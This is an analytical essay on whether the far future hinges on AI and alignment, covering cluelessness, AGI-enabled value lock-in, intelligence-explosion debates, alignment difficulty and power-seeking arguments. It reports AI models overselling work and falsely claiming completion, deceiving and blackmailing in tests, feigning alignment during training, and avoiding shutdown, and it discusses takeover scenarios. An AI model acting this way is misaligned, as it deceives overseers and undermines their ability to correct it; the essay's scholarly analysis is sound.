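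Greaves thinks effective altruists face a harder problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when there are reasons to expect an action's remote effects to be good, other reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. A health programme that saves many children, for example, makes the next generation larger. This could strengthen a country's economy or strain it, and either outcome could affect its politics long afterwards. We cannot assume that such effects cancel out, because there are specific reasons to expect each one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

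Greaves and MacAskill deny that cluelessness defeats longtermism. They think it is too pessimistic to insist that funding AI safety research is no more likely to make AI safer than to make it less safe. In their view, even someone who can't settle on one probability and uses a range instead should find that the benefits exceed those of bednets across the whole range. They acknowledge that this is contentious and list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case. Their reply is more effective for ranges in which the benefit is small but positive than for ranges that include net harm.

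### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the range does include harm. The essay is part of his series on what he calls unawareness. Many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, and we can describe others only vaguely. For instance, "misaligned AIs take over" covers so many different futures that it is unclear how to value it. Like MacAskill's European of 1600, we may also lack ideas that would change our view of what helps.

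DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) restates the argument in three steps. First, to prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone's good, we need grounds to think that a better-informed version of ourselves would expect it to have better total consequences. Second, if our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such grounds. Third, our picture of effects across the whole future is too coarse. Any single number for an action's expected value would be arbitrary, so he uses a range that covers every reasonable way of filling in the gaps. He counts one action as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

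He applies this to a person deciding whether to work on AI safety. The work might prevent a takeover, but it might also speed up AI or make companies complacent, and a future that humans control might be worse than the person assumes. The work does good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others, and the same is true of every alternative, including doing nothing. He concludes that we cannot decide what to do based on the total good, but we can still decide based on honesty, compassion and other moral reasons.

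Several people have replied that the unknown effects should cancel out, because we have no idea whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that this ignorance is different from knowing that good and bad effects balance exactly, and that discovering a new consideration would upset any such balance. Greaves and MacAskill had already proposed treating everything nobody has thought of as one more possible outcome, with its own probability and value. This keeps the usual mathematics, but DiGiovanni thinks any value given to that outcome is arbitrary.

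Another reply is that our judgements about what helps need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni says we have no direct evidence that they are, at least for total consequences. Good results in short-range forecasting are indirect evidence that they are, but effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made apparently helpful actions look harmful.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that people are also unaware of many consequences of their everyday choices, yet they don't suspend judgement about which medicine to take. DiGiovanni replies that in such cases we understand the mechanisms well or have a record of success in similar situations. *The Train to Arbitraryland* stresses that nobody has shown where trustworthy best guesses end and arbitrary ones begin. Alignment research probably falls somewhere in between, because researchers can check whether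 a training method improves a model's behaviour but not how that improvement affects the next million years.

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of trying to estimate total welfare. This approach may well justify work on AI, for example because that work could prevent many deaths this century, but the justification would not depend on the premise that the far future matters most.

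The dispute is far from settled. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*) invited essays responding to DiGiovanni and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique strong enough to change the debate.

### How many choices qualify

Thorstad argues that few real choices meet the conditions under which far-future effects outweigh all others. Defenders of the premise can accept much of this, since Greaves and MacAskill make their claim only about the most important decisions.

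Tarsney (2019) suggests in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that suitable choices may be rare because the features that make something worth influencing also tend to make it unpredictable. If people can change something important, others are likely to change it again. By contrast, we can be confident that our region of the universe will still contain more than a million galaxies in a million years, because nobody can change that. Initials carved deep into a remote rock may last thousands of years, partly because nobody cares enough to remove them.

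Tarsney sees lock-in as a possible exception. If an event fifty years from now will fix the course of the next million years, people need only predict far enough ahead to influence that event, though they would still have to know which result to aim for. He also mentions strategies that could help in many futures, such as saving money for later altruists or improving how governments make decisions. Even these require some foresight, since someone could seize or misuse the fund.

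In GiveWell's 2014 post on the far future, Holden Karnofsky objected to how people use such arguments. He accepted that most of the good we do may come through effects on later generations, and he saw no obvious flaw in Bostrom's claim that the possible population of space outweighs every present concern. But he refused to let that claim dominate his decisions, because it rests on specific predictions about the distant future that are supported by little except speculation. He argued that people who see no reliable way to make a huge difference to the far future may do best by making a small but robustly positive difference to the present.

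His main evidence was that the historical developments that look best in hindsight, such as the steam engine, mostly came from people pursuing tangible benefits. He knew of few successes by people acting on theories about the far future. The comparison is lopsided, because far more people have tried to solve immediate problems than to shape the far future. He also argued that the feedback from practical work teaches people things they could not have planned to learn.

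Karnofsky made an exception for people who understood a speculative project well enough to judge it. He said he would take more such risks himself as he learned more, and two years later he did so with AI.

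## How machine intelligence could settle the course of the far future

To claim that the far future is sensitive to machine intelligence, we need a reason to expect AI to produce lasting differences. In Tarsney's model, differences would last only if the events that nullify them became very rare. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that AI could make these events rare. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

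They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not assume superintelligence. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run state was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain plausible afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is a moment after which all powerful actors hold values from a narrow range and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

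Finnveden and colleagues claim that in a world with AGI, it will be possible to preserve detailed values without losing any information, and that institutions run by AGI could pursue those values faithfully until something outside stops them. They also claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

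### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves only part of what people think. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technologies have created. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time learning how its founders wanted it to apply their principles. Those principles could be complex, such as making all future decisions democratically.

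Digital storage also allows error correction. Suppose that each copy of some data has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of a wrong result falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred million. The same method works for computation, and the extra work is manageable, since the corrected version of a task of *w* operations needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*.

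This works only if errors occur independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages everything in it at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

### Carrying them out

Institutions today depend on people, who have desires of their own. AGI systems could do this work without such desires if someone knew how to align them, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody does yet. They think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. The systems would not need to be more capable than people. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors. The founders might even accept systems that only roughly shared their values, since future generations of humans would not preserve those values perfectly either.

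Keeping the systems aligned is a further problem, because they have to learn in order to act competently, and learning could change their goals, as it often does in humans. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. For difficult decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and let them vote. It could also use interpretability tools to look for changes in a system's goals.

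Voting among copies removes random drift, but it does not help if the same argument persuades every copy. The institution would then have to keep its systems away from that argument. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an extreme institution might halt progress in philosophy, or even all technological progress. Stability is therefore harder for a society that wants to keep learning what is good than for a stagnant one.

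### Protecting them from disruption

Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years. AI systems that ran on nuclear power or stored energy could survive that. If the institution already had uncontested military and economic power, it could build far more loyal AI systems than there were people to oppose it, so its opponents would be weak.

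In the extreme case, the institution could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight processors with roughly as much computing power as a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour, and the price is likely to fall. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that this much control would be needed. Preventing people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space without permission might be enough. Their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised. An alien civilisation could also defeat the institution, but according to the models they cite, humanity is unlikely to meet one for billions of years.

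### Why past regimes did not last

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons why powerful people who wanted to keep things as they were have failed, and explain why each might stop applying.

**Foreign intervention.** Foreign conquest ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also destabilise a state by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders to threaten it in either way. No world government has ever existed, but the technology to run one is recent, so the lack of past examples is weak evidence about the future.

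When a ruler dies, the successor may hold different views. Caplan considers such successions by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Medicine might eliminate ageing, and AI systems do not age, so this source of change could weaken. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing.

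**Social and technological change.** Farming brought larger groups together and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Changes like these would end once people or machines had invented every major technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one coalition was so far ahead that no invention could let a rival catch up.

**Internal rebellion.** Many revolts succeed because soldiers or police join them or refuse to stop them. A regime whose soldiers and police were loyal AI systems would not have this weakness. With a large enough advantage in power, it could also defeat everyone else.

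Sandberg's figure suggests that removing one cause of instability may add little stability while the others remain. A dictator who never ages can still lose a war or fall to a coup. Lock-in therefore requires several conditions together, above all aligned AI and some way to end military competition.

### How confident the three authors are

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They do not claim that the future must depend heavily on what people do now. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that its founders could not later change. Perhaps most people would reach similar conclusions about what is good if they thought for long enough, so it would matter less who was in charge at the start. They also do not claim that stability would require great effort, since values might settle by default once people stopped ageing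 and technology stopped changing.

They consider the arguments about storage and protection solid, but are less certain that AI systems would stay aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, which could simply stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years, and they put the chance that this is feasible at 20% or more.

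### Extinction and loss of control

AI could also determine the far future by killing everyone or by taking control from people. MacAskill discusses both in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and argues that extinction would determine less than it seems to. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the civilisations that replaced us would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nothing could replace us.

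After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks the takeover would be bad for the far future must therefore think that this civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill expects most readers to think so, but he argues that they then can't also believe that the quality of future civilisations is unpredictable.

Failure to align AI would therefore not keep the future open. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers don't solve the problem in time, the more likely result is a world controlled by misaligned AI, though they take no position on whether that world would be stable. Whether misaligned systems would seek power is a separate question.

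### Shares of wealth that stop changing

In a 2014 post on capital accumulation, Christiano described how a group could gain lasting influence without a takeover or a world government. He started from a deliberately simple model in which people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls today's resources controls what they produce. People who care mostly about the future invest everything, while others consume part of what they have. The investors' share grows until they own nearly everything, and after that the distribution of resources hardly changes.

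In a hypothetical example, patient investors start with 1% of the world's wealth, which grows at 5% a year, while everyone else's grows at 3%. The investors own about 6.5% after a century and more than 99% after five centuries. If everyone were equally patient, the investors' share would stay at 1%.

Owners' shares of the world's wealth have not persisted like this in the past, and Christiano thought the main reason was that people have always been the most valuable resource. However much of the world someone owns, they cannot control the next generation. Once machines do nearly all the work, value will lie in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which an owner can keep and direct. Christiano found it plausible but far from certain that an owner's share could then persist. His model assumes stable property rights, which war, taxation and revolution have often changed. It therefore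 depends on the same protection from disruption as the argument about institutions.

### MacAskill's case that it may happen this century

MacAskill goes further than Finnveden and colleagues, arguing that lasting effects are reasonably likely within our lifetimes. He uses "persistent path-dependence" to mean effects that roughly meet Garfinkel's conditions for leverage and last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

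Some of his mechanisms would give people more control over what comes after them. A ruler could live indefinitely, or fill the army and police with copies of himself. People could choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their own children. A future dictatorship might need little surveillance, because its designers could create a population that sincerely supported it. People might also permanently alter their own minds, for example by making their faith immune to evidence.

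Disruption from outside would also be less likely if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. The groups that first settle them could then keep them for as long as they liked. Even a fair auction of star systems would favour whoever happened to be rich at the time.

A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. It might be secure for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks it may already be possible, since AGI could arrive before a regime that entrenches itself today loses power.

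His overall estimate is that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, and the estimate has a precise meaning. If *V* is the eventual value of the future and *S* is the state of the world in 2100, then

Var(*V*) = E[Var(*V* | *S*)] + Var(E[*V* | *S*]).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew how this century had gone. The second is the part that this century settles. MacAskill estimates that the second term is a third of the total, which leaves two-thirds still open in 2100. He attributes most of that third to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI, so those two dangers together account for less than a sixth of the total variance. These are one philosopher's judgements, and he says he is not confident that the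 events he describes will occur. If his estimates are right, only part of the future's sensitivity to AI is sensitivity to alignment.

### The lack of precedents

Garfinkel raised the historical objection in his 2018 talk. Choices about the major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but he found few other choices that have lasted even for centuries, and fewer still where people could have predicted which option would be good. He also doubted that anyone would soon make truly irreversible decisions about AI, even if progress was quite rapid.

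MacAskill replies that past change does not imply future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. If death, invention and conquest have kept societies changing, a technology that weakens all three could let them stabilize. This answers the objection well on persistence but less well on foresight, because nobody can observe how a given set of values would work in a world of digital minds.

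### Competition

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) described lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Like Finnveden and colleagues, he thought technology could remove most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and a government's limited ability to monitor its people. The exception was military competition, because digital societies could still attack one another. Critics on the blog Overcoming Bias had argued that this would keep the world changing.

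Karnofsky saw several ways competition might end. The first country to automate research could, within months, gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be too hard to conquer. Even if competition continued, its result might be predictable, because the most ambitious and hardest-working beings would come to fill most of the galaxy.

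That leaves him with three possible long-run futures: governments lock in whatever they choose, competition selects the same kind of beings everywhere, or society stays truly open. He argues that this century is still of great importance if it decides which of them comes about. The argument depends on that condition, because if competition would win whatever anyone does, the far future would be predictable but present choices would not affect it, and the premise would fail.

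Karnofsky also argued that an open society gets a new chance to choose lock-in every year, whereas even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. He was far from confident in this reasoning, and thought most of his wider case did not depend on it.

### Whether an intelligence explosion is likely

Much of the case for a near-term lock-in relies on very fast progress. MacAskill expects that capabilities would grow so quickly that a small lead could become a decisive advantage. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.

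*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the stronger claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Many defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

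Thorstad argues that such claims need very strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A famous 1960 model projected that world population would grow hyperbolically and become infinite by 2026. He also expects good ideas to become harder to find. New drug approvals in the United States per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell by a factor of eighteen. A *Summary* of the paper adds that Bostrom assumes improving AI rapidly becomes easier as systems become more capable, while Thorstad reads the history of hardware as evidence that it has become harder.

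Diminishing returns alone do not rule out acceleration, however. In a simple growth model, let *A* be the level of AI technology and *R* the amount of research effort. Progress rises with effort and becomes harder as technology advances:

growth rate of *A* = *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>.

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If humans do all the research and their number stays fixed, growth slows as *A* rises. If AI does the research and effort grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Growth then accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Thorstad's examples show that β is above zero, but not whether it is larger than λ. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could hold back even a huge number of AI researchers.

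Measurements from 2026, reported by Bengio and colleagues, show rapid growth in the length of programming tasks that AI agents can complete. Since a lot of the work of building AI is programming, this growth makes it harder to dismiss the idea that machines could take over much of that work. But research also involves choosing questions and judging results, and task length doesn't measure how much each unit of research effort advances the field. The figures are therefore stronger evidence for a growing *R* than for an explosion.

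Thorstad's objection also does not affect much of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, which requires only human-level AI. Lock-in could still happen if progress is slow, though it may come later and without any country gaining a sudden lead.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did over decades. Before a new method has large effects, someone has to turn it into a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. They think this takes time however fast laboratories progress, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, so people can notice problems and correct them.

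Garfinkel's later work partly supports them. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) finds that technologies with many uses typically transform societies very gradually, because frictions delay their effects, but he allows that AI could turn out to be revolutionary. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than as disagreements about the technology itself. If so, better measurements of AI systems may not settle these disputes.

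Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will remake the whole economy in a few years. It is less reassuring about political power, since a government could automate its army and police long before most firms had reorganised. Gradual change can also end in lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues describe a society that becomes a little more stable each decade, with no single moment when anyone decides to make its values permanent. Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes, but only if they still have the power to do so when they notice them.

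### Feasibility and timing

The claim that lock-in is feasible has strong support, provided that AGI arrives, someone can align it, and one power or a stable group of powers no longer faces serious rivals. Its weakest part is the assumption that AI systems' goals would stay fixed while they kept learning. None of the objections shows that lasting control is impossible.

Another argument is that lock-in will probably happen eventually. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is under 10% after a century, about 63% after a thousand years and 95% after three thousand. Even a very small yearly chance makes lock-in likely over millions of years, but this reasoning doesn't show that it is likely in our lifetimes.

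The case for expecting lock-in soon depends on further assumptions about when AGI arrives, how concentrated power becomes, and whether those who hold power want to make their position permanent. MacAskill cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. As evidence of the motive for lock-in, he points to the long record of rulers trying to entrench themselves, from the medieval crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's purges. For illustration, an 80% chance of AGI this century, a 50% chance that a lasting concentration of power follows, and a 50% chance that those who hold that power then use it for lock-in give a 20% chance of lock-in overall.

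A probability of that size would make the far future sensitive to how AI develops this century. It would also mean that the decisive choices are more likely to face later generations, or never arise.

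## How much of the outcome turns on alignment

The far future could depend heavily on AI but very little on alignment research. This would be true if AI systems were going to pursue their developers' goals without that research, or if no amount of it could make them do so.

### Three cases

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but enough focused work can prevent it. Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in this intermediate scenario.

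For a simple model, call these the easy case, the hopeless case and the open case. Let *e* be the credence (degree of belief) that the problem is easy, let *c* be the credence that it is open, and let *s* be the chance of success if it is open. Then

chance of alignment = *e* + *c* × *s*.

More research changes only *s*, so Δ*p* = *c* × Δ*s*. Suppose someone's credences are 50% for easy, 20% for hopeless and 30% for open, with a 40% chance of success in the open case. The overall chance of alignment is then 50% + 30% × 40% = 62%. If extra work raises the chance of success in the open case to 45%, the overall chance rises by 1.5 percentage points, to 63.5%.

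The same work achieves much less according to someone who is confident either way:

| View | Easy | Hopeless | Open | Gain from the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 points |
| Confident optimist | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0.4 points |
| Confident pessimist | 3% | 92% | 5% | 0.25 points |

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about almost everything, yet both should expect little from more alignment research.

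The model leaves out one benefit of research, which is that it can reveal which case we are in. Anthropic warns that a hopeless case might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist. Evidence that alignment methods fail could persuade governments and companies not to build such systems. For someone who thinks the hopeless case is 20% likely, evidence that made a timely halt one percentage point more likely in that case would add 0.2 percentage points to the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

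### Why some researchers find the problem tractable

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough, partly because language models acquire an understanding of human values by learning from vast amounts of human writing. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever have such an understanding. He also points to smooth progress. If no single new model can suddenly gain a decisive advantage, developers can fail many times and learn from each failure.

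In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) is more cautiously optimistic. Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote an internal memo in early 2025 because he was worried about deception and cheating in new models. By the end of that year, simple changes to training data had made Anthropic's models behave much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result.

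Leike argues that people can leave the job of aligning superintelligence to an AI system if they build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They can check its work because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually have worked out how to align superintelligence, the system can too. In his account, Claude already writes almost all of the team's research code and runs standard experiments mostly by itself.

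Leike admits that researchers are still working on "easy mode", since they can read and understand what today's models produce. His team also made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks where success is hard to define, which make up a good deal of research. He thinks researchers can work around this by measuring progress where they can and having models replicate each other's findings. A commenter on the post replied that closely related models will make the same mistakes, whereas human science corrects itself because different groups make different ones.

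Ryan Greenblatt's experience also counts against relying on automated researchers. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, he describes systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. They do this mostly on larger and harder tasks. An audit that looks for blackmail could miss this behaviour, but the behaviour would do great damage in a system whose job was to find flaws in alignment methods.

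Garriga-Alonso's optimism implies that more speculative research adds little. Leike's optimism doesn't imply this, because he thinks people can solve the problem if they keep working on it, which puts him in the open case. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2023) had earlier also given some weight to the easy case. He saw a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one hardly grew.

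### Why others think present methods will fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who leads it, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their central claim, quoted in Lawfare, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

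Their main reason is that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Engineers use a mathematical procedure to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until the system produces good outputs, but they don't choose its goals directly. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking why good outputs may be misleading. Humans evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food that led their ancestors to eat healthily, but the same taste led people to eat unhealthily once they could invent fast food. Similarly, a system's goals might produce helpful behaviour during training and very different behaviour once it has many more options.

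*The problem* (2025), an introduction that first appeared on MIRI's website, argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, so not knowing which goals it will have is no reason to expect a good outcome. MIRI also expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with the field's current methods.

These claims are about present methods, so they don't rule out better ones. But if nobody can develop them in time, the problem is hopeless in practice, and people should work on stopping the technology instead.

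The argument from possible goals is weaker than the argument from sweets. Most possible arrangements of metal do not fly, but we can infer little from this about what an aircraft factory will produce. Similarly, an AI's goals depend on how training selects them. The argument from sweets addresses this by comparing training with evolution, but the comparison is imperfect. Unlike evolution, developers can examine what they produce and correct it, as long as the system doesn't learn to deceive them. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Mechanize is defending its own work in AI, but the objection is fair, because the book's confidence goes well beyond what an analogy can support.

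Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, makes a more moderate case for worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models fairly well aligned, but thinks this is little evidence of how hard the problem is, because the difficult parts have not arrived yet. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks alignment may well be as hard as Apollo.

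One difficult part is supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. Developers can now correct a model because they can tell when it has done something wrong, and they will lose that ability when its actions become too complex to follow. Another is making sure that a model behaves well for reasons that will still apply in situations nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger had described three ways this could go catastrophically wrong:

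- Learning to predict text could by itself produce a misaligned system. He gave this a 5–10% chance of being a catastrophic problem, and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
- Reinforcement learning could bring out a misaligned character from the many that a model can imitate, to which he gave 10–15%. This has happened, but the resulting characters were easy to catch, partly because they wrote their plans down. More capable models might hide better.
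- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could reward systems for acquiring money and influence. He gave this 20–25% and still finds it the most worrying. A system with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to act aligned during training, so that its developers did not change those goals.

Other recent assessments fall between the extremes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) rates the problem as harder than the steam engine and probably easier than Apollo, and guesses that researchers are 10–20% of the way to solving it and not on track to finish in time. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. An essay OpenAI published in September 2026 calls for "extreme caution" and expresses concern that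 nobody is prepared for continued rapid progress.

Anyone who takes both Leike and Hubinger seriously should give the open case substantial weight. Both work at the same company, which has a commercial interest in people believing it can make its models safe, but they agree on what remains unsolved.

### Would capable systems seek power?

A misaligned system could be merely unreliable. The far-future argument needs something worse, and its defenders usually suppose that misaligned systems would seek power over people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an influential version of this argument, which he announced as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He made six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it:

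1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all power (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential (95%).

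Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Leike and Hubinger mainly disagree about the 40% for alignment difficulty. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the grounds for that figure and for the 65% on power-seeking. If the power-seeking figure fell to 13%, the product would fall to about 1%.

Thorstad criticizes instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all want power because it helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful for many goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity.

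A misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous. It might only care slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad also argues that the standard examples of failure involve very simple systems. One agent, rewarded for having no visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

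This last test is weak evidence because it shows that the model understands the moral objection, while the worry is about systems that understand morality but don't act on it. Transformer notes that experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour have produced blackmail and deception.

Thorstad is more persuasive about the mathematical arguments. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems in 2021 that seem to show that most agents would avoid being switched off. They define the power of a situation *s* as

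Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward in *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward an agent can collect starting from *s*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have, so power is the ability to do well whatever one's goals turn out to be.

In a simple invented example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can stay in either of two places. The three outcomes get rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in a random order. Shutting down has a power of 2, the average reward. The room has a power of 8/3, because the agent can pick the better of its two places. The room is the best choice in four of the six possible orders, and shutdown is best in the other two. The theorems show more generally that a situation that offers more options is at least as good as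 one that offers fewer under most ways of rearranging the rewards.

Thorstad responds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If a Dreamland with six states replaced shutdown in the example above, it would contain the best outcome in six cases out of eight, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. So either developers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or counting options does not predict what agents do.

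He thinks that good values aren't a matter of luck just because most possible values are harmful. Most rearrangements of his own values would have him rob or murder an old lady he could help across the street, since there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. But it isn't luck that he helps her, because his upbringing shaped his values. Training likewise shapes an AI system's values.

Thorstad therefore shows that catastrophic power-seeking does not follow from the usefulness of power alone, but he does not show that it is unlikely. Defenders need specific assumptions about how developers train their systems. Hubinger supplies one in his argument about long tasks, where he argues that training that rewards making money over long periods may well select for systems that gather resources. Developers have done little training of that kind so far, so this part of the case is still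 a prediction.

### What the risk estimates measure

Published estimates of the risk from AI measure different things. Carlsmith compared his estimate with several older ones, and Transformer reports newer ones from David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
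| Future of Humanity Institute survey, 2008 | Superintelligent AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, 2017 | The long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, for example extinction (no date) | 5% (median) |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | about 5% (range 0.1–40%) |
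| Dalrymple, January 2026 | AI causes human extinction, even with no further progress on alignment | 5–8%, down from 40–50% |
| Amodei, reported in 2026 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

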